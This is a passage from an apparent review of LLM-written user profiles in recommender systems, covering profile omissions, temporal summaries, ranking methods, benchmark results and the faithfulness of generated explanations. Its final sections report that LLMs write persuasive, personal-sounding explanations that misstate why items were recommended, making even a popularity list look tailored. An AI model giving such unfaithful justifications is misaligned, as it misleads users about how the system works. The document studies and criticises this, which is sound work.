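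Some instructions encourage such omissions. One streaming study's prompt calls for "enduring themes and recurring patterns", so the LLM would probably leave out a single jazz tune. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately removes outliers, on the grounds that people sometimes watch a blockbuster just because their friends want to. It repeatedly deletes the item whose absence would change the LLM-written profile most. In Tom's sample, that would probably be the jazz tune.

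The simplest remedy is to count before summarising. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) gives an LLM up to 150 films per user and requires one section listing the top five to seven genres with their approximate shares, and another listing genres that are notably absent. This format would require Tom's profile to include a line for classical music.

But a mention in the text may not be enough. Arustashvili and Balog (2025), in *SciNUP*, had LLMs write profiles of 1,000 researchers from their earlier papers, then tested how well these predicted what the researchers cited later. Broad profiles gave worse recommendations than narrow ones with all three methods they compared in detail. One broad profile listed black holes, cosmic rays and the quantum Hall effect, but the software had to match all the words in it at once.

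### From a lost taste to narrower recommendations

The Deezer study measured how well profiles matched people and predicted their listening. It did not measure whether the tastes missing from a profile received fewer recommendations over time, so it is still a hypothesis that Tom will now hear less jazz and that the feedback loop will make each new profile more one-sided.

The hypothesis might not hold, because many services also use a behavioural embedding, which still reflects Tom's jazz plays when the text omits them. Spotify got its best ranking results by combining text and embedding. However, *Towards Next-Generation Recommender Systems* (2025) found that LLMs recommended less accurately for interests that fewer users share, so a minority taste could be at a disadvantage even when the profile includes it.

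The closest test so far had mixed results. In *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026) studied 10,000 users of a streaming platform with about 240,000 films, programmes and sports broadcasts. They compared two ways of representing each user, the average of the embeddings of everything the person had watched and the embedding of an LLM-written summary. The rest of the recommender had the same design in both cases.

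With summaries, the items in each user's top ten were about 4 per cent more different from one another, so individual lists did not get narrower by this measure. But the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's top ten fell by about 80 per cent, and the recommended items were more popular. Since the number of places to fill stayed the same, the average recommended item must have appeared in about five times as many lists.

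Sabouri and colleagues suggest that LLMs and embedding models were trained on far more text about popular titles, which biases the summaries towards those titles, but they did not test this separately. The 4 per cent figure also doesn't show what would happen to Tom, because a list can mix rock, pop and soul and score well for variety while containing no jazz. The test ran once on past data, so it did not measure change over time.

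Google's live test suggests the opposite, though its system includes a remedy. The LLM also proposes three new interests for each one it finds. For every request, the system picks one existing and one new interest at random and looks for matching videos. If Tom's profile listed rock, jazz and classical, each would be equally likely to be picked, however often he played it.

Over more than thirty days, viewers with these profiles engaged with 0.04 per cent more topics than a control group, and the number of viewers with several lasting interests rose by 0.03 per cent. Both effects are tiny but statistically significant, and neither is a narrowing. The later ranking stage gave new interests 41 per cent fewer showings than existing ones, although viewers were 13.6 per cent more likely to watch a video from a new interest once they saw it. The experiment does not show what effect the summaries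 would have had without the random choice and the suggestions.

### Separating recent from lasting tastes

A single summary has to reconcile what someone likes now with what she has always liked. Sabouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of LLMs in Temporal User Profiling for Recommendation*, have the LLM read the history twice. One prompt asks for recent trends and the other for preferences that have persisted. The software turns both summaries into embeddings and combines them:

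profile = *α* × recent + (1 − *α*) × lasting

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and the software calculates it for each user from the two embeddings.

Suppose Ines has spent a month watching Japanese dramas. In the earlier two-number embeddings (crime plots, slow pace), her recent summary might be (0.2, 0.9) and her lasting one (0.9, 0.3). If *α* is 0.7, her combined profile is (0.41, 0.72). *Tokyo Story*, at (0.1, 0.9), then scores 0.69 and *Rififi*, at (0.8, 0.4), scores 0.62. With the lasting summary alone, *Rififi* would have won by 0.84 to 0.36. (The real system replaces this simple multiplication with a small neural network, which did much better.)

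On Amazon film and television data, using two LLM-written summaries, one of a user's recent tastes and one of their lasting tastes, placed 17 per cent more of the right items in the top ten than using an average of item embeddings. Recall in the top twenty was 0.0223 with two summaries, 0.0199 with the average and 0.0178 with a single summary. In this test, an LLM-written profile beat the average only when it separated recent from lasting tastes. On video games, the gain in the top ten was 3 per cent, and combining recent and long-term averages without an LLM did better. The researchers suspect that players' tastes are more stable, which would leave less difference between recent and lasting tastes.

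The method did less well on the streaming platform. With one summary, it found 31 per cent fewer of the right items in the top ten than a plain average of the user's past items did, and with two summaries it found 22 per cent fewer. About 18 per cent of users were "explorers", meaning that nothing they watched in the test period had appeared in their earlier history. For them, both versions beat the average, most reliably in the top hundred, where the gains were 9.5 per cent with one summary and 11.4 per cent with two. Everyone else returned to at least one familiar title, which an average of past items is good at finding.

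A service could therefore pay for summaries only where they help, as *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) proposes from the same data. But the service would have to identify explorers in advance, which is difficult. People with shorter and more varied histories were more likely to be explorers, but the correlations were weak (−0.30 for length and 0.11 for variety). Summaries also pull recommendations towards popular titles, and this plan would concentrate that effect on the people who are looking for something new.

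Splitting a profile into recent and long-term summaries helps a minority taste only if the taste is recent. Ines's month of Japanese dramas takes up most of her recent summary, while Tom's classical music, a steady tenth of his listening, is a small part of both his summaries.

### Several profiles for one person

*ProEx* gives each user four profiles. An LLM first writes an ordinary profile. It then lists what the user liked and disliked, infers further preferences, and writes three new profiles that must be worded differently from the first. During training, the software mixes the four profiles in random proportions and favours predictions that stay accurate whatever the mixture. It averages the four profiles when making recommendations.

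The embeddings of the original profiles were close together, while those of the new profiles were much more spread out. Recall in the top twenty was 0.1533 on Amazon books, compared with 0.1483 for the best competing method that used LLM-written text. The figures were 0.1308 and 0.1230 on Yelp businesses, and 0.1473 and 0.1433 on Steam games. These are gains of roughly 3 to 6 per cent.

In a test on the books, one of the extra profiles made recommendations clearly worse when the software used it alone. Forcing an LLM to write a different profile can evidently make the result less accurate. The rule also requires only that the descriptions differ, not that each covers a separate taste, so all four of Tom's profiles could be about rock.

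Clustering deals with this more directly. PersonaX, a system that *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) adapts for comparison, groups similar behaviour first, then has the LLM write a profile from each group. Tom would get separate rock, jazz and classical profiles instead of one paragraph covering all three. The builder has to decide how similar two items must be to share a group. When the adapted version set this too strictly, most groups contained a single item. If it is too loose, Tom's jazz and classical music could end up in one group, with a profile that suits neither.

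Summarising a history also requires a rule for small clusters. Wang and colleagues dropped clusters with few videos when they prepared their training data. This removes accidental clicks but could equally remove a new or occasional interest. Setting the cut-off as a share of each person's history would at least treat light and heavy users alike.

Like the item personas of Kim and colleagues, separate user profiles help only if the service matches each one separately. If it averaged Tom's three profiles, as *ProEx* does with its four, it would compare every jazz record with a blend that is two-thirds about something other than jazz.

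## Using the profiles to rank items

Once a service has a text about Ines and a text about *Rififi*, it needs to turn them into a score. It can embed both texts and compare the embeddings, or feed the embeddings into a model that also learns from user behaviour. It can also give the texts to an LLM and ask it to rank the films. The film recommender that Ebrat and colleagues built combines all three methods.

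### Comparing the texts

The usual score is the dot product, the multiply-and-add sum that gave *Rififi* 0.84 and the musical 0.15 for Ines. For a user *u* and an item *i* with *n* numbers each, it is

*s*(*u*, *i*) = *u*₁*i*₁ + *u*₂*i*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*i*ₙ

Cosine similarity divides this sum by the product of the two lists' magnitudes. A list's magnitude is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. On this measure, *Rififi* scores 0.99 and the musical 0.71. The gap shrinks because much of the musical's low dot product came from its small numbers overall.

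Comparing user and item profiles directly has two weaknesses. A profile can show that someone likes science fiction but not help choose between two science fiction films. User and item profiles are also written differently. In a sample of Amazon book data, *ProMax* found that their embeddings fell into clearly separate regions because different prompts had produced them. "Enjoys carefully planned heists" is more like other sentences about people than like a plot summary. *ProMax* therefore searches for suitable items by representing each user as the average embedding of the profiles of items they have already chosen. Ebrat and colleagues use the same four fields in user and film profiles, which should reduce the mismatch.

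Google's video platform uses the profile text more loosely, to narrow the set of videos. Wang and colleagues take two interests from the viewer's profile, one established and one new, and let a model choose among videos related to those interests based on the viewer's past behaviour.

### Combining text with behaviour

Ebrat and colleagues use the profiles as the starting input to a model of user behaviour. They build a graph with a point for each user and each film, and link each user to the films they rated highly or poorly. Each point starts with the embedding of its profile. A neural network then updates each point's embedding three times, mixing in information from its neighbours and learning which neighbours to weight more heavily. By the end, Ines's embedding reflects her profile, the films she rated, the other people who rated them and what else those people watched. A film's score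 for Ines is the dot product of its embedding and hers.

The network learns by reducing a measure of error. Ebrat and colleagues use Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR), which Steffen Rendle and colleagues introduced in 2009. BPR takes a user *u*, an item *i* that the user liked and an item *j* that should rank lower, and computes

loss = −ln σ(*s*(*u*, *i*) − *s*(*u*, *j*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

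For Ines, with *Rififi* as *i* and the musical as *j*, the difference in scores is 0.84 − 0.15 = 0.69 and the loss is 0.41. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.10. Training adjusts the embeddings to lower the average loss over many such pairs, so the model learns the order of items rather than their exact ratings. Ebrat and colleagues add a second term to the loss that rewards a high cosine similarity between users and the films they liked.

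The choice of *j* affects how much the system narrows what people see. Many services record only what people watched, so they pick *j* from the items a user hasn't watched. If the service never showed Ines *Tokyo Story*, training may push it down her list as though she had rejected it.

### Asking an LLM to reorder the candidates

Ebrat and colleagues tried four ways of having an LLM reorder the graph network's top candidates:

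- The LLM sees all twenty films in one prompt and returns them in order.
- The LLM compares two films at a time. Sorting twenty films this way takes about seventy comparisons if the software chooses the pairs well, while comparing every pair would take 190.
- The LLM orders overlapping batches of five, and the software merges the results.
- The LLM gives each film in a batch of five a score from 0 to 100. Each film appears in three different batches, and the software averages its scores. Ebrat and colleagues call this relevancy scoring, and for twenty films it takes twelve prompts.

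Averaging helps because an LLM's ranking depends partly on the order of the films in its prompt. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three small open LLMs the same 25 films or books in twenty shuffled orders. The paper's agreement scores imply that 15 to 21 per cent of item pairs swapped order in the ranking between one shuffle and another. Averaging over three shuffles reduced this to between 10 and 14 per cent.

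However, more stable rankings are not necessarily more accurate. The averaged rankings were not reliably more accurate, and the method that most often placed a correct item in the top five was by far the least consistent. Bito and colleagues tested models with three to seven billion parameters, and larger models may well be more consistent. A builder can easily check a model's consistency by shuffling the candidates and running the prompt again.

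### Blending the two scores

Ebrat and colleagues don't let the LLM decide alone. The final score is

final = 0.8 × LLM score + 0.2 × graph score

Suppose the graph network gives *Rififi* 0.84 and *Tokyo Story* 0.36, the dot products from the earlier examples. According to her profile, Ines loves Japanese dramas, and she has watched many heist films lately. The LLM uses both facts and gives *Tokyo Story* 80 out of 100 and *Rififi* 60.

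| | Graph score | LLM score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rififi* | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.648 |
| *Tokyo Story* | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.712 |

The blend reverses the order. With equal weights, *Rififi* would have stayed ahead by 0.72 to 0.58, and the LLM's share has to exceed about 71 per cent before *Tokyo Story* wins. (The two scores must also cover a similar range. If the graph scores ran from 0 to 10, they would dominate despite their smaller weight.)

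Weighting the LLM's score this heavily also magnifies any mistake in the profile. If Ines's profile leaves out the Japanese dramas, the LLM might give *Tokyo Story* only 20, which would lower its final score to 0.232. Her high ratings for *Rashomon* and similar films still influence the graph score, but the graph score makes up only a fifth of the total.

### Results on MovieLens

Ebrat and colleagues report four measures. Precision is the share of recommended films that the user liked, and recall is the share of liked films that the system recommended. The other two measures also depend on where the liked films appear in the list. Suppose Ines likes only the second and third films on a list.

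- Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives each liked film a credit of 1 / log₂(rank + 1), then divides the total by the total for a perfect order. Her list scores (0.63 + 0.50) / 1.63 = 0.69.
- Mean average precision (MAP) takes the precision at each position that holds a liked film and averages these values, first for each user and then across users. Her list scores (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58.

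These results are for users with fewer than ten interactions in the smaller MovieLens dataset. LightGCN is a widely used graph method that learns from behaviour alone.

| Method | Precision | Recall | NDCG | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.700 | 0.121 | 0.347 | 0.196 |
| Graph network without text | 0.562 | 0.105 | 0.271 | 0.202 |
| With profiles as plain text | 0.555 | 0.241 | 0.314 | 0.319 |
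| With profiles in fields | 0.566 | 0.183 | 0.335 | 0.271 |
| Re-ranked in one prompt | 0.600 | 0.166 | 0.319 | 0.250 |
| Re-ranked in batches | 0.650 | 0.166 | 0.289 | 0.214 |
| Re-ranked in pairs | 0.693 | 0.244 | 0.380 | 0.234 |
| Re-ranked by relevancy scoring | 0.750 | 0.237 | 0.387 | 0.255 |

Relevancy scoring has the best precision and NDCG. Its precision is 0.750, compared with 0.700 for LightGCN, but its MAP is lower than that of both versions that use text without re-ranking. Adding text to the graph network barely changed precision, but plain text raised recall from 0.105 to 0.241. Text organised into fields has higher precision and NDCG than plain text but lower recall and MAP, so these results only partly support the paper's general claim that structure helps.

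The precision and recall figures are hard to reconcile. If three-quarters of ten recommended films were right, a recall of 0.237 would imply that each user had about thirty liked films to find, yet these users had fewer than ten interactions. Perhaps the lists were shorter or the group was defined differently. Either way, the table is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how well they would work for a new viewer.

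For everyone else, re-ranking beat the graph network only on precision. Ebrat and colleagues conclude that an LLM adds little to good embeddings when there is plenty of rating data. Using a stronger reasoning model didn't help much either. OpenAI's 4.1-mini gave the best results, while its reasoning model o4-mini did about as well as Gemma-3 4B, a small open model.

### Results at Spotify

Fazelnia and colleagues tested whether a written profile adds anything to an embedding that Spotify had already refined on a very large amount of listening data. They trained the same ranking model on four representations of each listener to predict which tracks people would play later. The data contained 400,000 user-track pairs. The text and behavioural embeddings each had 120 numbers, so neither had an advantage in size.

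The main measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the position of the first right answer, averaged over all lists. A list whose first right answer is in second place scores 0.5.

| Representation | MRR |
|---|---|
| Written profile alone | 0.937 |
| Behavioural embedding alone | 0.956 |
| Both, joined end to end | 0.962 |
| Both, mixed by a learned gate | 0.961 |

Text alone did slightly worse than behaviour alone, and the combination did best. Adding text to behaviour raised the score by 0.006, which closed about a seventh of the 0.044 gap between behaviour alone and a perfect score. But only about 30 per cent of users got better predictions from the combination than from the behavioural embedding alone.

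Text can add information to behavioural data because it groups people differently. On average, fewer than one of a listener's five nearest neighbours by behaviour was also among their five nearest by text.

In a second test, the team trained a language model on 10,000 search sessions to rank search results. They measured NDCG over the top seven results and compared it with that of a model given no information about the user. A written profile raised the score by 0.9 per cent, a behavioural embedding by 1.7 per cent and both together by 2.2 per cent. The combined gain is less than the sum of the two, so the profile and embedding must contain some of the same information. On data from a different period, the gains from either one alone were inconsistent, but the combination still helped.

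A third test checked whether the LLM was using the listener's own tastes or just benefiting from a longer prompt. The LLM ranked five tracks, one of which the listener went on to play. The MRR was 0.776 with the listener's own profile, 0.656 with no profile, and 0.477 with a random other person's profile, compared with 0.457 for guessing. The LLM probably did better than chance without a profile because some tracks are more popular than others. That advantage almost disappeared when the LLM had someone else's profile.

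This is good evidence that the profiles contain real information about individuals. It also means the LLM follows a profile even when the profile is wrong, so a taste missing from the profile could do more harm in an LLM re-ranker than in a system that uses the text as one of several inputs.

### Using profiles only during training

*ProMax* uses the written profiles to train an ordinary behavioural model on items that a user has never encountered, for which Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR) has little information. The finished recommender does not use the profiles.

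It starts by compressing each profile's embedding to 32 numbers. For each user, it then converts the similarities between profiles into probabilities:

*p*(*i* | *u*) = e^(*s*(*u*, *i*)/τ) / the sum of the same expression over all items

The setting τ, here 0.2, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the closest matches. If *Rififi* and *Tokyo Story* were the only two films, and Ines's similarities to them were 0.9 and 0.7, their probabilities would be 73 and 27 per cent. *ProMax* adds a term to the training loss that pulls the behavioural model's probabilities towards these values. *Tokyo Story* now counts as fairly likely to suit her, even though she hasn't seen it.

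*ProMax* weakens the pull when a profile's probabilities are spread thinly across the catalogue, because it treats this as a sign of uncertainty. That makes sense for a vague profile, but someone with wide tastes might also have a flat spread and so get less help.

A further step extends each user's history:

1. The system finds the 100 users with the most similar profiles and collects the items they chose.
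2. It scores each item by its similarity to what the user already likes, divided by the square root of the number of similar users who chose it. An item that 25 of them chose has its similarity divided by 5, which holds back the most popular items.
3. An LLM reorders the candidates and the system adds the best few to the user's history. The number depends on how active the user is. Someone with 12 items, where the next activity level starts at 15, gets four more.
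4. The behavioural model trains on both the real and the extended history, and learns to make similar predictions from each.

*ProMax* raised LightGCN's recall in the top twenty by 11 to 16 per cent, from 0.1411 to 0.1603 on Amazon books, from 0.1157 to 0.1338 on Yelp and from 0.1348 to 0.1500 on Steam games. It also beat *ProEx* by 2 to 5 per cent, using one profile per user where *ProEx* uses four. The LLM's reordering in the third step helped only slightly, so a builder could leave it out.

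Fairly regular users, between the median and the top quarter of activity, gained the most and also received the most added items. Text can therefore help people with a reasonable amount of history if the system uses it to suggest what that history lacks.

### Training the LLM to write more useful profiles

An LLM usually writes profiles without any feedback on whether they lead to good recommendations. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, supply that feedback. For each pair of a user and an item, their LLM notes a few clues from both histories, writes itself an instruction about what to describe, and then writes a profile of each. A second, fixed LLM reads only the two profiles and predicts the user's star rating. The first LLM receives a reward of

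1 − |actual rating − predicted rating| / 4

A prediction of four stars for a book that the user gave five receives a reward of 0.75. Over many rounds, reinforcement learning makes high-reward kinds of profile more common.

On Yelp reviews, predictions based on the user's raw recent history were wrong by 1.12 stars on average. Ordinary profiles cut the error to 0.72, and letting the LLM write its own instructions barely changed it (0.71). Training with feedback cut it to 0.66, and combining feedback with self-written instructions cut it to 0.51. The results on Amazon music and books followed much the same pattern.

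Chen and colleagues also had the system pick the right item out of ten. On Yelp, it put the right business first 56 per cent of the time when the other nine were random, and 34 per cent of the time when a collaborative filtering model chose nine plausible alternatives. The second figure is the relevant one because a real re-ranker works with plausible candidates. The study also left out users and items that had not appeared in the training data, so it doesn't show how feedback would affect cold start.

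When the LLM writes the two profiles together, it can emphasise whatever the user and the item have in common, so an album might be "funk-rock" for one listener and "polished pop" for another. This evidently helps prediction, but neither the album nor the listener has one stable description that a person could inspect and correct. Writing the profiles in pairs also takes a lot of computation, since ranking twenty candidates requires twenty pairs.

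*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) proposes a reward that avoids much of this. An LLM writes several candidate profiles from the user's history alone, and an embedding model combines each profile with that history. A profile gets a higher reward if the resulting embedding is close to an item the user chose and far from items the user didn't choose. The system can then store one profile per user that still suits the ranking task.

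### When text helps

Text helps most where there is little behaviour to learn from. Google's live test is better evidence than the MovieLens table because it involved real viewers over more than thirty days. Watch time rose by 0.04 per cent and active users by 0.03 per cent, and most of the improvement in satisfied watch time came from light users. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because an LLM can infer more from a short history, and because light users have fewer interests for a profile to cover.

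*SAILRec* (2026) inserts behavioural embeddings into an LLM that already reads text. The gains were larger where there was a rich history and smaller for new films, which suggests that predictions for new films still depend mainly on the text.

Text also helps people whose next choices differ from their past ones. In the streaming study by Sabouri and colleagues, LLM-written summaries beat averages of past items only for the "explorers", who rewatched nothing. They argue that the average lies close to the items a person has watched, which is ideal for finding more of the same. A summary's position depends on its wording, so it lies further from any particular item and can match something unfamiliar.

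On this evidence, a builder should keep the behavioural embedding and add text to it for most users with a long history. An LLM re-ranker is harder to justify except for newcomers, because it takes much more compute than comparing stored embeddings, and Ebrat and colleagues found little benefit from it for other users.

### Which studies measured range

Almost all of these results concern accuracy. Ebrat and colleagues describe their re-ranker as improving diversity, but they report no measure of it and list diversity among their aims for future work. *ProMax* reports recall and NDCG. Fazelnia and colleagues had an LLM score the "diversity" of each profile's text, but they didn't measure the variety of the tracks. Chen and colleagues group users by "preference diversity", meaning how much a person's star ratings vary. The "exposure" that Bito and colleagues measured refers to an item's position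 in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues counted the topics that viewers engaged with, which measures consumption. Only the streaming study measured the range of what users would be shown. With LLM summaries, the share of the catalogue that appeared in at least one user's top ten fell by about 80 per cent overall, and by 74 per cent among explorers, who benefited most from the summaries. Splitting an ordinary average into recent and lasting tastes, without an LLM, reduced that share by only about 6 per cent.

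But Sabouri and colleagues compared summaries with averages of text embeddings, not with collaborative filtering, which often favours popular items too. Summaries concentrated recommendations much more than the averages did, but a service that currently relies on collaborative filtering might see a far smaller change from switching to summaries.

Accuracy scores cannot replace this kind of measurement. An offline test counts a recommendation as right only if the user later chose the item, and the old recommender influenced which items the user could choose from. If nobody showed Ines *Tokyo Story*, a new system gets no credit for ranking it first, even if she would have enjoyed it, but would get credit for predicting another heist film. Every accuracy test already produces ranked lists, so it would take little extra work to count the genres in each user's top ten and the different films that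 appear across all users' top tens.

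## Writing an explanation for each recommendation

Ines's service ranks *Rififi* first among its films for her and shows a sentence under the title explaining why. An LLM can write that sentence from her profile and the film's, from reviews, or from the numbers inside the ranking model. All three methods can produce an explanation she would accept, but they differ in how closely it matches the real cause of the ranking.

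### Comparing the two profiles

Ines's profile mentions carefully planned heists, and the profile of *Rififi* includes the tags "heist" and "anti-hero". An LLM that looks for what the two profiles share might write, "You enjoy carefully planned heists with morally doubtful leads, and *Rififi* follows a thief fresh from prison who plans a jewel robbery in Paris." Ebrat and colleagues generate their explanations in a similar way, using the same prompt that re-ranks the films.

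Mistakes in a profile carry over into the explanation, so the LLM may well mention the invented detective.

Two profiles usually overlap in several places, and the most obvious overlap is often the least useful. "You like crime films, and this is one" is true of hundreds of titles. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that filters the overlaps before the LLM writes anything. The system traces paths from films the user has watched to the recommended film through features they share. It favours paths that fit the user's tastes and marks down features shared by much of the catalogue, so "crews of professional thieves" would rank above "crime" as a link between *Heat* and *Rififi*. The LLM then receives only a few of the best paths, which are also chosen to differ from one another.

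### Retrieving reviews

Sun and colleagues use their layered summaries as profiles of both users and items, and write explanations from them in three steps:

1. The system averages the embeddings of the user's reviews and the item's reviews to make a search query.
2. It retrieves the most similar review summaries from the whole collection, including other people's reviews of other items.
3. The LLM receives the profiles, the retrieved summaries and behavioural embeddings of the user and item. Its instruction for books is to explain in at most fifty words why the user would buy this one.

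The explanation for Ines might read, "You would enjoy *Rififi* for its almost unbearably tense robbery, its patient build-up and a crew you come to care about."

Retrieval helped only when the profiles were good. On Amazon books, retrieval raised the similarity between generated and reference explanations from 0.4347 to 0.4403 with layered profiles, but lowered it from 0.4319 to 0.4085 with profiles from a random sample of reviews. Sun and colleagues suspect that retrieval hurts when the retrieved reviews conflict with the profile. Retrieval is probably not worth adding when a builder samples reviews to save money.

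A high similarity score doesn't show that an explanation gives the system's reason for a recommendation. One of the reference explanations praises a restaurant for its steak, its cocktails and the chance to spot a celebrity. Those are reasons to enjoy the restaurant, but a recommender could easily have ranked it first without data on any of them. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object to using reviews as model explanations because it confuses a customer's opinion with the system's reasoning. They give the example of an older model trained on reviews, which "explained" a film with a sentence that began "i'm not a big fan of mel gibson".

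The instruction in the last step also presupposes that the user would buy the item. The LLM has to explain why, so it will probably make a case for any item, including one from the bottom of the ranking.

### Using the ranking model's own factors

Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, started from a ranking model that people can interpret. Matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering, describes each viewer as a combination of a few hidden factors, usually numbers with no clear meaning. Their version makes each factor a "user type" with a predicted rating from 1 to 5 for every film. Each viewer is a mixture of these types, in shares that add up to one.

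The model had five user types and was trained on ratings of 100 films by about 136,000 people. An LLM read each type's predicted ratings and wrote a description of it, such as "The Thrill Seeker" or "The Dark Explorer".

Suppose Ines is 60 per cent Thrill Seeker, 30 per cent Dark Explorer and 10 per cent Thought Provoker, and that these types would rate *Rififi* 4.6, 4.4 and 4.0. Her predicted rating is

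0.6 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 4.48

An explanation that follows this calculation could read: "Your ratings look like a mix of two groups, people who love suspense and people who like dark, unconventional stories. Both groups tend to rate *Rififi* highly."

The study's own explanations were vaguer, because the prompt included instructions to spark curiosity and leave out the weights of the user types. One recommended *Jurassic Park* for its "mix of epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition". Several participants complained that such explanations could apply to any film or any user.

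FIRE takes a similar approach with a different model. An LLM extracts user needs and item features from reviews, and software groups them into categories that a person can read. A conventional model uses these categories to predict whether the user will like the item. SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, then finds the most influential categories, and a second prompt turns them into a sentence. Even with these readable inputs, the model predicted users' opinions of Amazon films as accurately as the best of six alternatives.

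Explanations that use only the factors behind a prediction can be awkward. When all the influential categories described the user, FIRE's text had no item feature to mention. In other cases it linked unrelated things, such as spacious bathrooms and a wish for convenient dining. FIRE also selects categories by the size of their influence, whether they raised or lowered the prediction. A builder who copies the method should tell the LLM which categories did which, or a point against a film could appear as a reason to watch it.

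### Three kinds of truth

An explanation can be wrong about the item, the user or the ranking. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, call an explanation misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. An accurate explanation must be factual, meaning that it contains no falsehoods, and faithful, meaning that it represents how the system works. A faithful explanation can leave out inessential detail.

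They illustrate the two with *The Bourne Identity*. Recommending it to someone who liked *Casino Royale* "because it is also in Paris" is a factual error, since *Casino Royale* is not set there. An explanation that cites the film's spy protagonist is unfaithful if the service actually chose the film by collaborative filtering. A faithful explanation would be that people who liked James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* also liked this film.

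Wang also considers the user's preferences, and calls an explanation "preference-inconsistent" if it cites a real feature of the item that the user has not liked before and probably wouldn't like. For example, a prison drama about hope may suit someone who watches gentle, comforting films, but an explanation that praises its realistic suffering gives them a reason to avoid it. Nobody can directly observe what a user would like, so this judgement always depends on an estimate.

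Suppose the service ranked *Rififi* first by collaborative filtering alone, because viewers who liked *Heat* and *Inside Man* also liked it. Four possible explanations then compare as follows:

| Explanation | True of the film? | True of Ines? | The ranking's reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You like dogged detectives, and one hunts this crew." | No | Perhaps | No |
| "You like films set in Paris, and this is one." | Yes | No evidence | No |
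| "You like heist films, and this is one." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Viewers who liked *Heat* and *Inside Man* also liked this." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A true statement that is not the reason

The third explanation in the table is the hardest to catch, because Ines does like heists and *Rififi* is a heist film. But the LLM connected these two facts only after the ranking was finished. Collaborative filtering doesn't use genre labels, so the film's score for Ines would stay the same even if someone relabelled it as a musical in the catalogue. Said (2024), in *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models*, calls such texts justifications, because they argue that a recommendation makes sense without analysing how the algorithm produced it.

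Collaborative filtering can pick up a taste for heists from heist fans' overlapping ratings, so "because you like heist films" is often a fair summary. But the ratings could also overlap because, for example, the service promoted *Heat* and *Rififi* on the same page last month and many people watched both.

The difference matters when Ines acts on the explanation. If she tires of heist films and asks for fewer, the service might delete the phrase from her written profile, but a ranker that never reads the profile will keep recommending them.

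The gap is smaller when one LLM both ranks and explains, as in the system by Ebrat and colleagues, because the LLM at least had the shared themes in its input when it scored the films. Even in that system, the graph network picked the candidates and influenced the final score. The reason an LLM gives also may not be what determined its score.

Users can't be expected to notice when an explanation misrepresents how a recommendation was made. Manderlier and colleagues gave 326 people three film recommendations each. One group received no explanation, and the others received explanations based on the ranking model's user types, on films they had rated highly, or on both. The researchers regard the history-based explanations as unfaithful because the model doesn't compare a film with individual past favourites. Yet people who received these explanations agreed more strongly than those who received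 the model-based ones that the text helped them understand why they got the film, and even how the system works.

The differences were small, and the comparison is imperfect because the model-based prompt hid the user types that would have made those texts informative. But it does show that a feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. People were less satisfied with texts that combined both kinds of information than with texts that used only one, and some couldn't see how the films mentioned were connected.

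### Making a popularity list look personal

In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, a 2026 ExUM workshop paper, Oshchepkov and Tommasel tested what happens when there is no personal reason to give for a recommendation. They built three recommenders for each of two datasets, MovieLens and Last.fm: one used the tastes of similar users, one used matrix factorisation, and one gave everybody the most popular items.

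They took 50 users per dataset and the top five recommendations from each recommender. Each recommendation got five explanations, for a total of 7,500. One was a fixed template statement, for example that a film has broad appeal. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the other four from different prompts. The minimal prompt contained only the item and a sentence about the recommendation method. The second added the user's details, tastes and recent history. The third included an instruction to reason about the user's preferences first, and the fourth included an instruction to write like a critic with a personalised newsletter.

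GPT-4.1-mini also acted as the judge. It scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. These are the average scores for films:

| Recommender | Template | Minimal | User context | Reasoning first | Critic's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.22 | 4.15 | 4.34 |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.71 | 3.68 | 4.30 | 4.21 | 4.39 |
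| Most popular | 2.34 | 3.05 | 4.03 | 4.03 | 4.18 |

LLM explanations beat templates clearly and consistently once the prompt included information about the user. The popularity list scored 1.42 points below the similar-users method with templates, but only 0.16 below it with the critic's voice. On Last.fm, the gap shrank from 1.82 to 0.27.

The recommendations themselves hadn't improved. On average, 32 per cent of the top ten films from the similar-users method were right, compared with 18 per cent from the popularity list. The LLM had linked popular films to each user's tastes, although those tastes had played no part in choosing them.

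The transparency scores are even more worrying. For the popularity list, the template gave the true reason and scored 1.92 for films and 1.01 for music, while the LLM texts that drew on the user's tastes scored between 3.40 and 3.71. The judge received the user's profile, the item and the explanation, but apparently not a description of how the recommender chose the item. It could therefore assess whether an explanation suited the user, but not whether it gave the real reason for the recommendation.

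No people rated these explanations, and the judge may give higher scores to text from its own model. The same general pattern appeared when two smaller open models wrote the explanations, but the judge was the same. Human studies have found somewhat similar results, though. Said describes a study by Lubos and colleagues in which 97 participants preferred LLM explanations to simpler ones. In another he describes, by Silva and colleagues with 94 participants, personalised explanations seemed no more persuasive than generic ones unless the recommendations were random. If that result holds more widely, personalising an explanation makes the most difference when the recommendation is poor.

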